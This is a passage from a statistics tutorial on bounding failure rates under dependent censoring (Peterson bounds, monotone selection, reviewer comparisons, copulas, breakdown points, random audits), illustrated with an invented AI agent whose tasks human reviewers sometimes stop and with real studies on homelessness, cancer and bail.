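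Splitting the log by recorded features doesn't narrow the range either. In the version of the example with a warning flag, 20 of the 250 flagged tasks failed and reviewers stopped 150, so the failure rate for flagged tasks is between 8% and 68%. Of the 750 unflagged tasks, 19 failed and reviewers stopped 50, so their failure rate is between 2.5% and 9.2%. Averaging the two ranges, weighted by number of tasks, gives 3.9% to 23.9% again. The flag narrows the range only if the analyst also assumes something about how stopped tasks compare with continued tasks of the same flag status.

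### Homeless people whom interviewers could not find again

Manski's example comes from Irving Piliavin and Michael Sosin's study of people who were homeless in Minneapolis in late December 1985. The researchers interviewed a random sample and tried six months later to ask the same people whether they now had a home, but they could not find many of them.

| | First interview | Found again | Had a home | Lower bound | Upper bound |
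|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 106 | 64 | 21 | 21/106 = 20% | 63/106 = 59% |
| Women | 31 | 14 | 3 | 3/31 = 10% | 20/31 = 65% |

The upper bound for men adds the 42 who were missing to the 21 who had a home. The women's rate could be anything from 50 percentage points below the men's to 45 above it, so the bounds don't show that men found homes more often. A reader might conclude that they did if the missing people were dropped, which would give 33% for men and 21% for women. It is also unclear how the missing people would change the result, because someone with a new home may no longer visit the places where interviewers look, but someone who is still homeless may have left the city.

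Manski also estimated the bounds for men according to the weekly pay of the best job they had ever had. The range was 24% to 55% for men whose best job had paid $50 a week, and 23% to 66% for those whose best job had paid $600. The lower ends are almost equal, so nearly all of the widening comes from interviewers losing touch with more of the higher earners. He warns that the samples are small but considers the bounds informative, since they required no assumption about who went missing.

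### Bounds that change over time

The same reasoning works at any time t during a process. The only cases in doubt are those already stopped, because every other case has failed, has finished or is still running. The share that would have failed by t therefore lies between the share that has failed and the share that has either failed or been stopped. *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions* (Peterson, 1976) gave these limits for competing risks, and statisticians call them Peterson bounds.

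| End of stage | Failures so far | Stops so far | Peterson bounds | Estimate if stops were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 0.9% to 10.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25 | 180 | 2.5% to 20.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 39 | 200 | 3.9% to 23.9% | 5.4% |

The independent-censoring estimate stays close to the lower limit throughout. That is typical when failures are rare among the cases that continue.

Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, point out that a case stopped exactly at time t cannot have failed by t, because its failure would have come after the stop. In the test of ten devices, two had failed by hour 5, and the engineer had stopped one at hour 3 and another at hour 5. The share that would have failed by hour 5 is therefore between 20% and 30%. Counting both stops would give an upper limit of 40%, which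 is too high. The agent's tasks don't have this problem, because the reviewers stop tasks at the start of a stage and the table gives the position at its end.

### Why some curves between the limits are impossible

Any single value within the Peterson bounds is possible at its own time, but some combinations of values across times are not. For example, the share of tasks that would have failed without interruption cannot be 10.9% by the end of stage 1 and 11% by the end of stage 2, even though both figures are within the bounds. The first figure is true only if all 100 tasks stopped at the start of stage 1 would have failed in that stage. Another 16 tasks visibly failed in stage 2, so the total by then must be at least 12.5%.

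The statistician Martin Crowder found the general rule that the gap between the true curve and the lower limit never shrinks over time. The gap at time t is the share of cases that were stopped but would otherwise have failed by then, and a case that has failed stays failed. If the final rate is 3.9%, no stopped task would ever have failed, so the true curve must match the lower limit at every time.

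Bedford and Meilijson proved that Crowder's rule and the upper limit are almost enough to determine which curves are possible. A technical condition on the upper limit is also needed when failures and stops can happen at any moment. A curve that followed this limit exactly would require every stopped case to fail at the instant it is stopped, but the failure must come at least slightly later. The condition always holds when stops happen only at fixed stages.

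How much Crowder's rule adds depends on the data. In an extreme example from Bedford and Meilijson, devices have a constant hazard of 1 per hour, and at the start someone with perfect foresight removes every device that would fail in the first hour. An analyst knows that the hazard is constant but not its value. Peterson's limits allow an average lifetime of anything from 1 to 7.38 hours, and Crowder's rule narrows this to exactly 1 hour. Just after the first hour, recorded failures arrive at a rate of e^(−1), or 0.37 per original device per hour. With a constant hazard λ, all failures, recorded or not, then arrive at a rate of λe^(−λ), which is at most e^(−1) and reaches that value only at λ = 1. The rate of recorded failures can't exceed the rate of all failures, so λ must be 1.

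Sampling error removes much of the gain. In simulations with 1,000 devices and a true hazard of 1 per hour, the 90% lower confidence limit averaged 0.29 with Crowder's rule and 0.12 with Peterson's limits. In the earlier example, machines leave service at a constant 10 per 1,000 hours, and the failure rate could be anything from 3 to 10. The rule excludes only 10 itself from that range.

### Comparing two systems

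Suppose a second agent fails on 2% of its tasks and reviewers stop 30%. Its observed rate is about half the first agent's 3.9%, but its uninterrupted rate could be anywhere from 2% to 32%. The difference between the two uninterrupted rates (second minus first) lies between 2 − 23.9 = −21.9 points and 32 − 3.9 = 28.1 points. This range is 50 points wide, which is the sum of the two agents' interrupted shares.

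Showing that one system is safer, without assuming anything about the stopped cases, requires its observed failure rate and stop rate to add up to less than the other system's observed failure rate. The second agent, which failed on 2% of its tasks, would meet this standard only if reviewers stopped less than 1.9% of them. Few pairs of supervised systems are likely to meet it, which is a good reason to distrust rankings by observed failure rate.

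*Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2006) makes a comparison of this kind. Age-adjusted cancer mortality in the United States was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, and many people concluded that the war on cancer, which President Nixon declared in 1971, had failed. Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease fell sharply. Smoking and obesity raise the risk of both diseases, so some of the people who would previously have died of heart disease were probably at high risk of cancer. Assuming that the two causes of death were independent would hide this, so the paper calculates Peterson bounds on cancer survival for 1970 and 2000.

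Comparing kinds of case within one log is difficult for the same reason. In the invented example, the failure rate is between 8% and 68% for flagged tasks and between 2.5% and 9.2% for unflagged ones. These ranges overlap slightly, so the log isn't quite enough to prove that flagged tasks are riskier, even though 20% of the flagged tasks allowed to continue ended in failure, compared with 2.7% of the unflagged ones.

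A regression can sometimes narrow the bounds, because it links many kinds of case through one formula. Suppose a monitor scores tasks 0, 1 or 2, and the bounds on the failure rate are 2% to 4% at score 0, 5% to 25% at score 1 and 8% to 10% at score 2. If the failure rate rises in a straight line with the score, the rate at score 1 is halfway between the other two, so it must be between 5% and 7%. Each extra point on the score adds between 2 and 4 percentage points. The narrowing comes entirely from the straight-line assumption, and the analyst has still assumed nothing about why reviewers stopped so many tasks with a score of 1.

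Willems and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. The analyst chooses a time and a formula that links recorded characteristics to the chance of an event by that time. The formula can be the form that the Cox model takes at a single time. The analyst then tests values for each characteristic's effect and keeps those for which the predicted risks fit inside the Peterson bounds for every kind of case, allowing for sampling error. Because the formula applies only at the chosen time, an effect can differ between the first hour and the tenth. Continuous characteristics such as age would create infinitely many bounds to check, so the analyst checks averages over small groups of similar cases, which makes the results slightly wider.

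Willems and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of formula matters, and they provide a test that can reject a formula that doesn't fit. But a wrong formula can still pass, especially for kinds of case that people nearly always stop, because the Peterson bounds for those cases are too wide to rule it out.

### Comparing two forecasts of the same cases

The bounds can be much tighter when the two things being compared share the same unknown outcomes, as when analysts test which of two models better predicts how long cases will survive. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), so lower is better. If a model gave a stopped case a 90% chance of surviving to some later time, its score for that case is either 0.01 or 0.81, depending on the unknown outcome. A forecast of 50% scores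 0.25 either way, so confident forecasts about stopped cases widen the bounds most.

Now suppose a second model gave the same case an 80% chance of surviving, which scores 0.04 if the case survives and 0.64 if it fails. Both models are scored on the same outcome, so the first model's score is either 0.03 lower than the second's, if the case survives, or 0.17 higher, if it fails. Bounding each model separately would ignore this and give a much wider range, from 0.63 lower to 0.77 higher.

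*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* uses this fact, along with the one behind Crowder's rule, that a case cannot have failed at one time and be intact later. From these it derives sharp bounds on the difference between two models' scores, averaged over a period. If the upper bound is negative, the first model is better whatever happened to the censored cases. In tests on three real data sets, the bounds confirmed the usual ranking, which assumes independent censoring, only for a set of mortgage prepayments with little censoring. For the other two, the data alone could not support the ranking.

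### Adding sampling error

Both ends of the range are proportions estimated from 1,000 tasks, so they have sampling error, which the bounds so far have ignored. The lower end, the share of tasks that failed, is 3.9%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The upper end, the share that either failed or were stopped, is 23.9%, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

An analyst can build a confidence interval to cover either the whole range or just the true rate. Extending each end of the range by 1.96 standard errors covers the whole range with 95% confidence and gives 2.7% to 26.5%. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that a narrower interval can cover the true rate with the same confidence. The true rate cannot be near both ends of a wide range at once, so in practice the interval can miss it on only one side. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is therefore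 enough, which gives 2.9% to 26.1%.

The shortcut fails when interventions stop very few cases. The two ends of the range then almost coincide, the confidence interval can miss the true rate on either side, and the analyst needs a multiplier of 1.96 again. Imbens and Manski's method gradually raises the multiplier to 1.96 as the range narrows. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that their method relies on a very precise estimate of the range's width when that width is close to zero, and he proposed intervals that do not need such precision.

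The choice makes little difference for the invented tasks, because the stops add 20 percentage points to the interval's width and sampling error adds only about three. With 100,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval for the true rate would be 3.8% to 24.1%.

### No failures, but a few stops

Sampling error and stops combine in a less obvious way when nobody has seen a failure. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks with no failures and no stops. The failure rate may still be above zero, and the usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run of 1,000 successes would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p = 0.3%. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of cases.)

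If reviewers stopped 10 of the 1,000 tasks, all 10 might have failed. The upper limit is then about 1.7%, the rate at which 10 or fewer failures in 1,000 would have a 5% chance. That is more than five times the limit with no stops, although the log still contains no failures. A single stop raises the limit to nearly 0.5%. An analyst who drops the 10 stopped tasks and reports no failures in 990 would still get 0.3%, and readers could not tell from that figure that reviewers had intervened.

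For a system that rarely fails, the limit soon depends more on the share of tasks stopped than on the number tested, so more testing helps little. With 100,000 tasks, no failures and no stops, the limit is 0.003%. If reviewers stop 1% of those tasks, it is about 1.05%, some 350 times higher.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, wrote that even with modest censoring the Peterson bounds are "generally too broad to be useful". They gave this as one of two main reasons why statisticians routinely assume independence. The other was that the data can never contradict the assumption.

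Their own data partly support the objection. They studied 167 men with advanced prostate cancer who died of cardiovascular causes, counting the 113 deaths from heart attacks as events and the 54 from strokes or blood clots in the lung as censored. At 51 months, the bounds on survival were 17% and 43%, with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 31%. At four months, when little censoring had happened, the bounds were much closer, at 86% and 90%. The bounds are wide when many outcomes are missing, but they may be quite usable for an analyst who can study a shorter period.

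Bounds can stay wide even after some assumptions are added. Goldsmith-Pinkham discusses a paper by Manski and Francesca Molinari on how many people had caught Covid-19 in the spring of 2020, when few had been tested. Even with some assumptions about the untested, the infection rate in New York on 24 March could have been anywhere from 0.2% to 57.8%. Manski and Molinari could still conclude that, if the reported deaths were accurate, the infection was substantially less deadly than the reported figures implied, because so many infections had gone uncounted. Goldsmith-Pinkham compares such results to a Rorschach test, because one reader will see the width as a defect and another as an honest account of what policymakers knew. He finds them very hard to present in a research paper and suggests using bounds as a supplement.

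Manski argues for starting with the bounds because they separate what the data show from what the analyst has assumed. In his 1992 paper, he argues that researchers with the same data often reach different but logically valid conclusions because they begin from different assumptions. Journals and the public reward strong findings, which tempts researchers to assume more than they can defend. He recommends first establishing what the data show by themselves, and then what each further assumption adds. In the invented agent's case, the bounds make clear that two analysts who put the failure rate at 5.4% and 15.9% agree on every entry in the log and disagree about how good the reviewers are.

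This argument seems to support reporting the bounds more strongly than it supports reporting only the bounds. Every value between them is possible, but some are more believable than others, and most people who have worked with reviewers would doubt both ends of the range.

Sometimes the bounds are enough for a decision. With sampling error included, the invented agent's failure rate is between 2.9% and 26.1%. Whatever the stopped tasks would have done, an operator who can tolerate 30% can do without the reviewers, and one who can tolerate no more than 2% needs them. If the limit is 10%, the log isn't enough to decide. To do without the reviewers, the operator would need evidence that at most 61 of the 200 stops prevented a failure, ignoring sampling error.

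## Which assumptions narrow the bounds?

With no assumption about the stopped tasks, the invented agent's failure rate lies between 3.9% and 23.9%. Any narrower range depends on a disputable assumption about those tasks. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more. It therefore makes sense to try weak assumptions first, in case they settle the question.

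### Stopped tasks were at least as risky

Many operators would accept that their reviewers are no worse than a lottery at picking out tasks that will fail. In terms of the table, the tasks stopped at a given stage were at least as likely to fail as those that continued from the same point. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call this kind of assumption monotone treatment selection and note that their results also apply to missing outcomes. With a single review, the bounds become

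**failure rate among unstopped cases ≤ uninterrupted rate ≤ observed rate + share interrupted**

For the table's totals, this gives a range of 4.9% to 23.9%. Working backwards through the stages raises the lower limit a little further. At stage 3, 14 of the 140 tasks that continued failed, so at least 2 of the 20 stopped tasks would have failed. The 320 tasks that continued at stage 2 therefore include at least 16 + 14 + 2 = 32 eventual failures, or 10%, so at least 8 of the 80 tasks stopped at that stage would have failed. The same step at stage 1 adds 5.4 more, which brings the minimum to 54.4 failures in 1,000 tasks and the range to 5.4% to 23.9%.

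The lower limit of 5.4% is the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Using recorded features can raise this limit. In the version of the example with a warning flag, weighting gave 7.0%, which becomes the lower limit if the stopped tasks were at least as risky as continuing tasks with the same flag status.

The assumption fails when reviewers stop tasks for being slow or expensive, if such tasks are safer than average. If every stop were of this kind, the inequality would reverse and the range would be 3.9% to 5.4%. An operator who records the reason for each stop can limit the assumption to stops that reviewers made out of alarm. If those were half of the stops at every stage, and the operator assumed nothing about the rest, the lower limit would be 4.6%.

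We can't use the log to refute monotone selection, because the assumption concerns only outcomes that nobody saw. Manski contrasts such assumptions with assumptions about the whole population, which we can sometimes refute with data.

Manski and Pepper also consider the related assumption that the average outcome never falls as some recorded quantity rises. For the monitor that scores tasks 0, 1 or 2, the bounds on the failure rate were 2% to 4%, 5% to 25% and 8% to 10%. If the true rate never falls as the score rises, the rate at score 1 can't exceed the 10% upper limit at score 2, so it lies between 5% and 10%. Assuming a straight line gave 5% to 7%. The assumption doesn't narrow the bounds when both limits already rise with the score, as they do from unflagged to flagged tasks. It would fail if, for example, the agent took so much extra care over high-scoring tasks that they became the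 safest.

### Reviewers who differ in strictness

An operator can also arrange for an assumption to be true. Suppose the operator assigns each of the 1,000 tasks at random to one of two reviewers, one lenient and one strict:

| Reviewer | Tasks | Failed | Stopped | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 500 | 26 | 60 | 5.2% to 17.2% |
| Strict | 500 | 13 | 140 | 2.6% to 30.6% |

Because of the random assignment, both groups of tasks have the same uninterrupted failure rate, apart from chance. That rate has to lie inside both ranges, so

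**highest observed rate of any reviewer ≤ uninterrupted rate ≤ lowest (observed rate + share stopped) of any reviewer**

The resulting bounds are 5.2% and 17.2%, which are 12 points apart instead of 20. Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) proves that, for any number of decision-makers, every value in the common range is compatible with the data, so the range can't be narrowed without a further assumption.

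The strict reviewer doesn't narrow the range here, because the lenient reviewer's bounds lie entirely inside the strict reviewer's. Combining two reviewers' bounds can narrow the range when they disagree about which tasks look dangerous. If one reviewer's range were 4% to 14% and another's 6% to 18%, the common range would be 6% to 14%, narrower than either.

At a failure rate of 5.2% to 17.2%, between 26 and 86 of the strict reviewer's 500 tasks would have failed if left alone. Only 13 did, so between 13 and 73 of that reviewer's 140 stops prevented a failure. At least 9% of the stopped tasks would therefore have failed, compared with 3.6% of the tasks the reviewer let through. Ignoring sampling error, this supports monotone selection for the strict reviewer. The comparison doesn't show how many of the lenient reviewer's 60 stops prevented a failure, but if monotone selection holds for them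 too, the lower limit on the failure rate rises to 26/440, or 5.9%.

This method requires tasks to be assigned to reviewers at random. If the operator sends difficult tasks to the more experienced reviewer, the two groups of tasks no longer share a failure rate. The reviewers must also affect the outcome only by stopping tasks. A reviewer who sends the agent helpful hints breaks this condition, as does a judge who sets fees or probation terms as well as deciding on release. Data can sometimes reveal such problems, because two ranges that don't overlap can't contain the same rate, but overlapping ranges don't show that the conditions hold.

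When many reviewers each handle few tasks, chance can push the lower limit too high. Suppose 20 reviewers handle 50 tasks each, and the underlying rate of observed failures is 4% for all of them. The reviewer with the most failures will typically see about five, so the analyst would set the lower limit at 10%. Manski and Pepper warn that bounds calculated this way tend to be too narrow in small samples, and they describe a correction.

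### What bail judges' decisions show

The best-known use of this idea involves judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The data show misconduct only among defendants who were released. In New York City, judges are assigned to cases nearly at random.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used this to estimate how risky white and Black defendants would be, on average, if judges released everyone. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to unequal treatment of equally risky defendants and the rest to differences in risk. According to a question-and-answer page about the study, also called *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*, 87% of the judges released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants.

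These single figures need more than random assignment. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) describes the additional step of plotting the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's leniency, then extending the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In the invented example, the lenient reviewer lets 88% of tasks through, of which 5.9% fail, and the strict one lets 72% through, of which 3.6% fail. A straight line through these two points gives a failure rate of 7.6% when all tasks are let through.

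Another formula gives a much higher failure rate, 16.3%. The lenient reviewer lets through an extra 16% of tasks and sees extra failures equal to 2.6% of tasks. Chen and colleagues show that the ratio of these figures, 2.6/16, equals the overall failure rate if the tasks on which reviewers differ are, on average, as risky as tasks in general. Both 7.6% and 16.3% lie within the range of 5.2% to 17.2%, and we can't use the log to choose between them.

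Chen and colleagues consider their condition too strong for many applications. They tested it on 10,459 home loans, with ten simulated loan officers deciding which outcomes to reveal. Prediction models trained using the ranges were more accurate than those trained using the single values, even in simulations where the condition was true. Chen and colleagues suggest the ratio is hard to estimate precisely.

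In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) reanalysed the New York data without extending any trend. Their bounds on the racial disparity were only moderately wider than the range of estimates Arnold and colleagues obtained from different trend shapes, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The bounds also suggest that the defendants judges detain would, if released, commit more misconduct than those they release. That supports monotone selection for these judges, who are instructed to detain only high-risk defendants.

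Researchers often assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release. Kolesár and colleagues show that this assumption doesn't narrow the bounds on what would happen if judges released everyone. It helps here only if researchers also assume that the ranking follows risk. If the two reviewers of the invented tasks rank them identically, the strict one stops 80 tasks that the lenient one would let through, and 13 of those, or 16.3%, would fail. If the 60 tasks that both would stop are at least as likely to fail, the lower limit rises from 5.2% to just over 7%.

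Changing how reviewers behave is harder to evaluate than choosing between them. If the operator gives every task to the lenient reviewer, the observed failure rate will be about 5.2%, the rate already in the log. But if the operator tells the strict reviewer to stop only 12% of tasks, that reviewer may start letting through tasks that neither reviewer lets through now. For this reason, Kolesár and colleagues got no useful bounds on misconduct by newly released defendants under a quota that raised most judges' release rates to those of the most lenient tenth. They had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, using data on panels of judges who rule on the same cases. An operator could collect similar data by showing the same tasks to two reviewers.

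### How much riskier were the stopped tasks?

Monotone selection limits how safe the stopped cases could have been, but not how dangerous. Slud and Rubinstein limit both, using a ratio called ρ (rho). At any given time, ρ is the hazard that already stopped cases would have had if they had continued, divided by the hazard of cases still under observation. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a ratio of 0 means that no stopped case would ever fail, and an infinite ratio means that each would fail at the next opportunity.

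Their calculation is a small change to Kaplan–Meier. If one of r running cases fails, the odds of failure for each were 1 to r − 1. For a stopped case they would have been ρ to r − 1, so

**chance that a stopped case survives this moment = (r − 1)/(r − 1 + ρ)**

In the test of ten devices, the engineer stopped one device at 3 hours. Later failures occurred at 4 hours, with eight devices running, and at 7 hours, with five running. If ρ is 2, the stopped device's chance of surviving past both times is 7/9 × 4/6, or 52%, so it counts as 0.48 of a failure. The devices stopped at 5 and 6 hours count as 0.33 of a failure each. Adding the three observed failures gives an estimated 41% of devices failing within 8 hours. If ρ is 1/2, the estimate is 34%. An engineer who is confident that ρ lies between 1/2 and 2 can therefore narrow the worst-case range of 30% to 60% to 34% to 41%.

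For the agent's tasks we also have to say how quickly the stopped ones would have finished. If those that didn't fail would have finished at the same pace as other tasks, the results are:

| Ratio of hazards | Uninterrupted failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 1/2 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 16.1% |

In Slud and Rubinstein's prostate cancer data, the worst-case bounds on survival at 51 months are 17% and 43%. Assuming ratios between 1/2 and 2 similarly narrows them to 26% and 36%.

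The limits are hard to choose. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the recorded risk factors of lost patients with those of patients who remain. In the version with a warning flag, the flag alone implies that 15.7% of stopped tasks would fail, about three times the 4.9% among tasks that continued. Limits of 1/2 and 2 would therefore have excluded the true ratio, even before accounting for what the reviewers noticed but the log didn't record. In the earlier comparison with a lottery, 60% of the skilled reviewers' stops prevented a failure, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10.

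### Copulas and sensitivity curves

A copula is a function that joins two distributions, here those of failure times and stopping times, with a chosen strength of dependence, measured by Kendall's tau. For two cases picked at random, tau is the chance that the one due to fail first is also due to be stopped first, minus the chance that it is due to be stopped second.

Fan and Liu (2013), in *Partial Identification and Inference in Censored Quantile Regression*, trace the method to Zheng and Klein, who showed in 1995 how to estimate the failure distribution when the copula is known. In 2001, Rivest and Wells found an explicit formula for a large class of copulas, each defined by a function φ. For the ten devices it amounts to

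**φ(S(t)) = the sum, over failures up to t, of φ(share running just after) − φ(share running just before)**

Choosing φ(u) = −log u makes failures and stops independent and gives Kaplan–Meier. A common alternative is the Clayton copula, with φ(u) = (u^(−θ) − 1)/θ and a tau of θ/(θ + 2). The share of devices running falls from 100% to 90% at the first failure, from 80% to 70% at the second and from 50% to 40% at the third. Putting these shares into the formula gives:

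| Kendall's tau | Estimated share that fails within 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 58% |
| Approaching 1 | 60% |

Plotting these figures gives a sensitivity curve, which shows how quickly the estimate moves away from Kaplan–Meier as dependence grows, and where a decision would change. If the devices are acceptable when no more than half fail, they pass if tau is no more than about 0.5. An engineer who knows only that the dependence is positive can use the range of the whole curve, 37% to 60%, as bounds on the failure rate.

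The choice of copula is also an assumption, but it matters little here. At a tau of 0.5, the Gumbel copula gives 49% instead of 50%. Choosing tau is a bigger problem, because few people know which value matches their own habits. An engineer who replaces anything that sounds odd, for example, has no obvious way to decide between 0.3 and 0.6.

### A model of preventive maintenance

An analyst can also model how people decide to stop something. Bedford and Meilijson accept independent censoring when a component stops because the public electricity supply has failed, but not when an engineer takes it out of service as a precaution. In that case, they think even a constant failure rate is a more realistic assumption than independence.

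In the 1990s the risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed the random signs model for such data. Every part has an age T at which it would fail. Some parts give a warning before then, such as a leak or a vibration, and the engineer removes them when it appears. The others fail in service. How early a warning comes may depend on T, but whether one comes at all may not:

**P(warning before failure | T = t) = the same value for every t**

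The parts that fail in service are then a random sample of all parts. Their ages at failure therefore have the same distribution as the ages at which all the parts would have failed, and the analyst can simply ignore the removals:

**P(T ≤ t) = failures in service by age t / all failures in service**

In Bedford and Meilijson's small data set, three of the five failures happen by time 5, so the model estimates that 60% of components would fail by then. That is between the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 47.5% and the 70% that would apply if each removed component had been about to break.

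Unlike independent censoring, this model can conflict with the data. It assumes that the removed parts would have had the same distribution of failure ages as the others, but that each left service before it could fail. So by any age, the share of removals that have happened must be at least as large as the share of failures. If a large data set shows that half the failures but only a fifth of the removals happened in the first year, the model is wrong. The five removals in Bedford and Meilijson's data meet this condition at every age.

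Passing the test is weak evidence. The invented tasks pass, with 50% of stops and 23% of failures happening by the end of stage 1, and 90% of stops and 64% of failures by the end of stage 2. But a lottery that ignores warnings could have produced the same log.

The model fails if some kinds of fault give more warning than others. Suppose slow wear produces vibrations but manufacturing defects break a part suddenly in its first months. Engineers then remove many of the worn parts before they break, so most recorded failures are early breakdowns and the parts look shorter-lived than they are.

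Random signs also transfers poorly to AI agents. A machine part eventually fails, but a task may finish without failing, so a reviewer can stop one that would not have failed. Random signs does not allow for such false alarms. Applied directly to the invented tasks, it treats every stop as a prevented failure, which sets q to 100% and the failure rate to 23.9%.

### Working backwards from a conclusion

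Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start with a conclusion and ask for the weakest assumption that supports it. That assumption marks the breakdown point, beyond which the conclusion no longer follows. The idea goes back at least to 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how closely a hidden factor would have to be linked to smoking to account for the whole association between smoking and lung cancer. Joel Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition in 1995.

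For the claim that the uninterrupted failure rate is no higher than some limit, the breakdown point is

**q = (limit − observed rate) / share interrupted**

With a limit of 10%, this is (10 − 3.9)/20, or 30.5%. The agent's failure rate exceeds 10% only if more than 30.5% of the stopped tasks would have failed. Other limits give other values:

| Limit on the failure rate | Breakdown point for q |
|---|---|
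| 5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 15% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 80.5% |

Even if the stops were independent of failure, the rate is not below 5%, because q is then 7.7%. The rate can exceed 20% only if at least four in five stops prevented a failure.

The data determine the breakdown point, so the analyst can report it as a single number with an ordinary margin of error. Masten and Poirier point out that this avoids the usual complaint that bounds are too wide. With 1,000 tasks, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% should use a breakdown point of about 25% instead of 30.5%.

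Readers can judge such a figure without understanding a model. People who have worked with the reviewers can discuss whether three in ten stops prevented a failure, and can go back over stops they remember. On Slud and Rubinstein's scale, the same 10% limit corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 4.3, and hardly anyone knows whether that is high. Readers who disagree about q can also use the same figure, whereas someone who rejects the random signs model can't use its estimate. These judgements may still be poor, because reviewers have an interest in believing that their stops mattered and probably remember the most alarming ones.

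A conclusion may depend on two doubtful assumptions. The identity behind the breakdown point also assumes that the tasks nobody stopped would end the same way without a reviewer. If they would fail one and a half times as often, they contribute 5.9 percentage points instead of 3.9, and the breakdown point for q falls from 30.5% to 21%. If they would fail twice as often, it falls to 11%. Masten and Poirier call the line through these pairs of values a breakdown frontier.

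They apply it to the wages of former child soldiers in northern Uganda, assuming that chance, in effect, determined who became a soldier and that soldiering didn't change how people would rank by wage. As long as the first assumption was true, their conclusions held even under fairly large failures of the second. But small departures from the first made the conclusions much more fragile.

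## How can the fate of interrupted cases be found out?

An operator who wants to know q can finish some of the stopped tasks and see what happens. In a random audit, the operator draws a random sample of the stopped tasks and lets the agent run each one to its end where failure does no harm, such as in a copy of the customer's system with no connection to the real one. Suppose the operator audits 50 of the 200 stopped tasks and 15 of them fail. The estimate of q is then 15/50, or 30%, and

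**uninterrupted rate = 3.9% + 20% × 30% = 9.9%**

Weighting gives the same answer. Each audited task represents four stopped tasks (200/50), so the 15 failures among the audited tasks count as 60. Adding the 39 failures in the log makes 99 in 1,000.

With 50 audited tasks, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from 19% to 44%, using Wilson's formula, which works better in small samples than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. The uninterrupted rate is therefore between about 7.7% and 12.7%, counting only the audit's sampling error. That range is too wide to show whether the rate exceeds an operator's limit of 10%. But the 50 reruns make both stops made by lottery (a q of 7.7%) and stops made by skilled reviewers (a q of 60%) look very unlikely, and the log alone could not rule out either.

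### How precision grows with the size of the audit

Score each audited task 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one score is q(1 − q), so the variance of the average of n independent scores is q(1 − q)/n. The identity multiplies q by the share interrupted, s, so the audit's contribution to the error in the uninterrupted rate is

**standard error = s × √(q(1 − q)/n)**

For the invented audit, the standard error is 20% × √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 1.3 percentage points. Including the sampling error in the observed failure rate and the share interrupted raises it to about 1.5 points.

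An operator with 100,000 tasks and 20,000 stops could afford to choose among larger audits:

| Tasks audited | 95% margin on the uninterrupted rate, if q is 30% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±2.5 points |
| 200 | ±1.3 points |
| 800 | ±0.6 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many reruns. The total number of stops doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger log doesn't require more reruns. The share of tasks interrupted does affect the number. A margin of one point takes about 320 reruns if reviewers stop 20% of tasks, but about 80 if they stop 10%.

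AI agents act partly at random, so the same task may fail in one rerun and succeed in the next. q is then the average chance of failure among the stopped tasks, and rerunning many tasks once estimates it more precisely than rerunning a few tasks repeatedly. Suppose half the stopped tasks have a 10% chance of failing and the other half 50%. Rerunning 50 tasks once each gives a standard error for q of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for rerunning 10 tasks five times each.

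### Why the sample has to be random

If someone picks the 50 tasks by hand, the operator learns only how those 50 would have ended. The log and the audit together contain 54 failures, and anywhere from none to all of the other 150 tasks could have failed, so the uninterrupted rate is between 5.4% and 20.4%. If the 50 are drawn at random, the operator can apply the audit's 30% failure rate to the other 150, because the selection doesn't depend on how likely a task was to fail or why the reviewer stopped it.

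Hand-picked samples can easily mislead. An operator might audit the shortest tasks because they are the easiest to recreate. If 60 of the 200 stopped tasks would have failed, but only 3 of the 50 shortest, the operator would estimate q at 6% and the uninterrupted rate at 5.1%, both too low. Asking reviewers to nominate cases would probably produce estimates that are too high, since reviewers are likely to remember the alarming ones.

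The tasks don't all need the same chance of selection. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), which deals with health records, allows investigators to set the chances using what they have already recorded, as long as they don't systematically leave out any group with missing outcomes. An operator could audit 40 of the 150 flagged stops and 10 of the 50 unflagged ones, weighting the results by 3.75 and 5 respectively. But if the operator leaves out every task that involves payments because the test system can't imitate a bank, the audit gives no information about those tasks.

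### Tracing patients who stopped coming to the clinic

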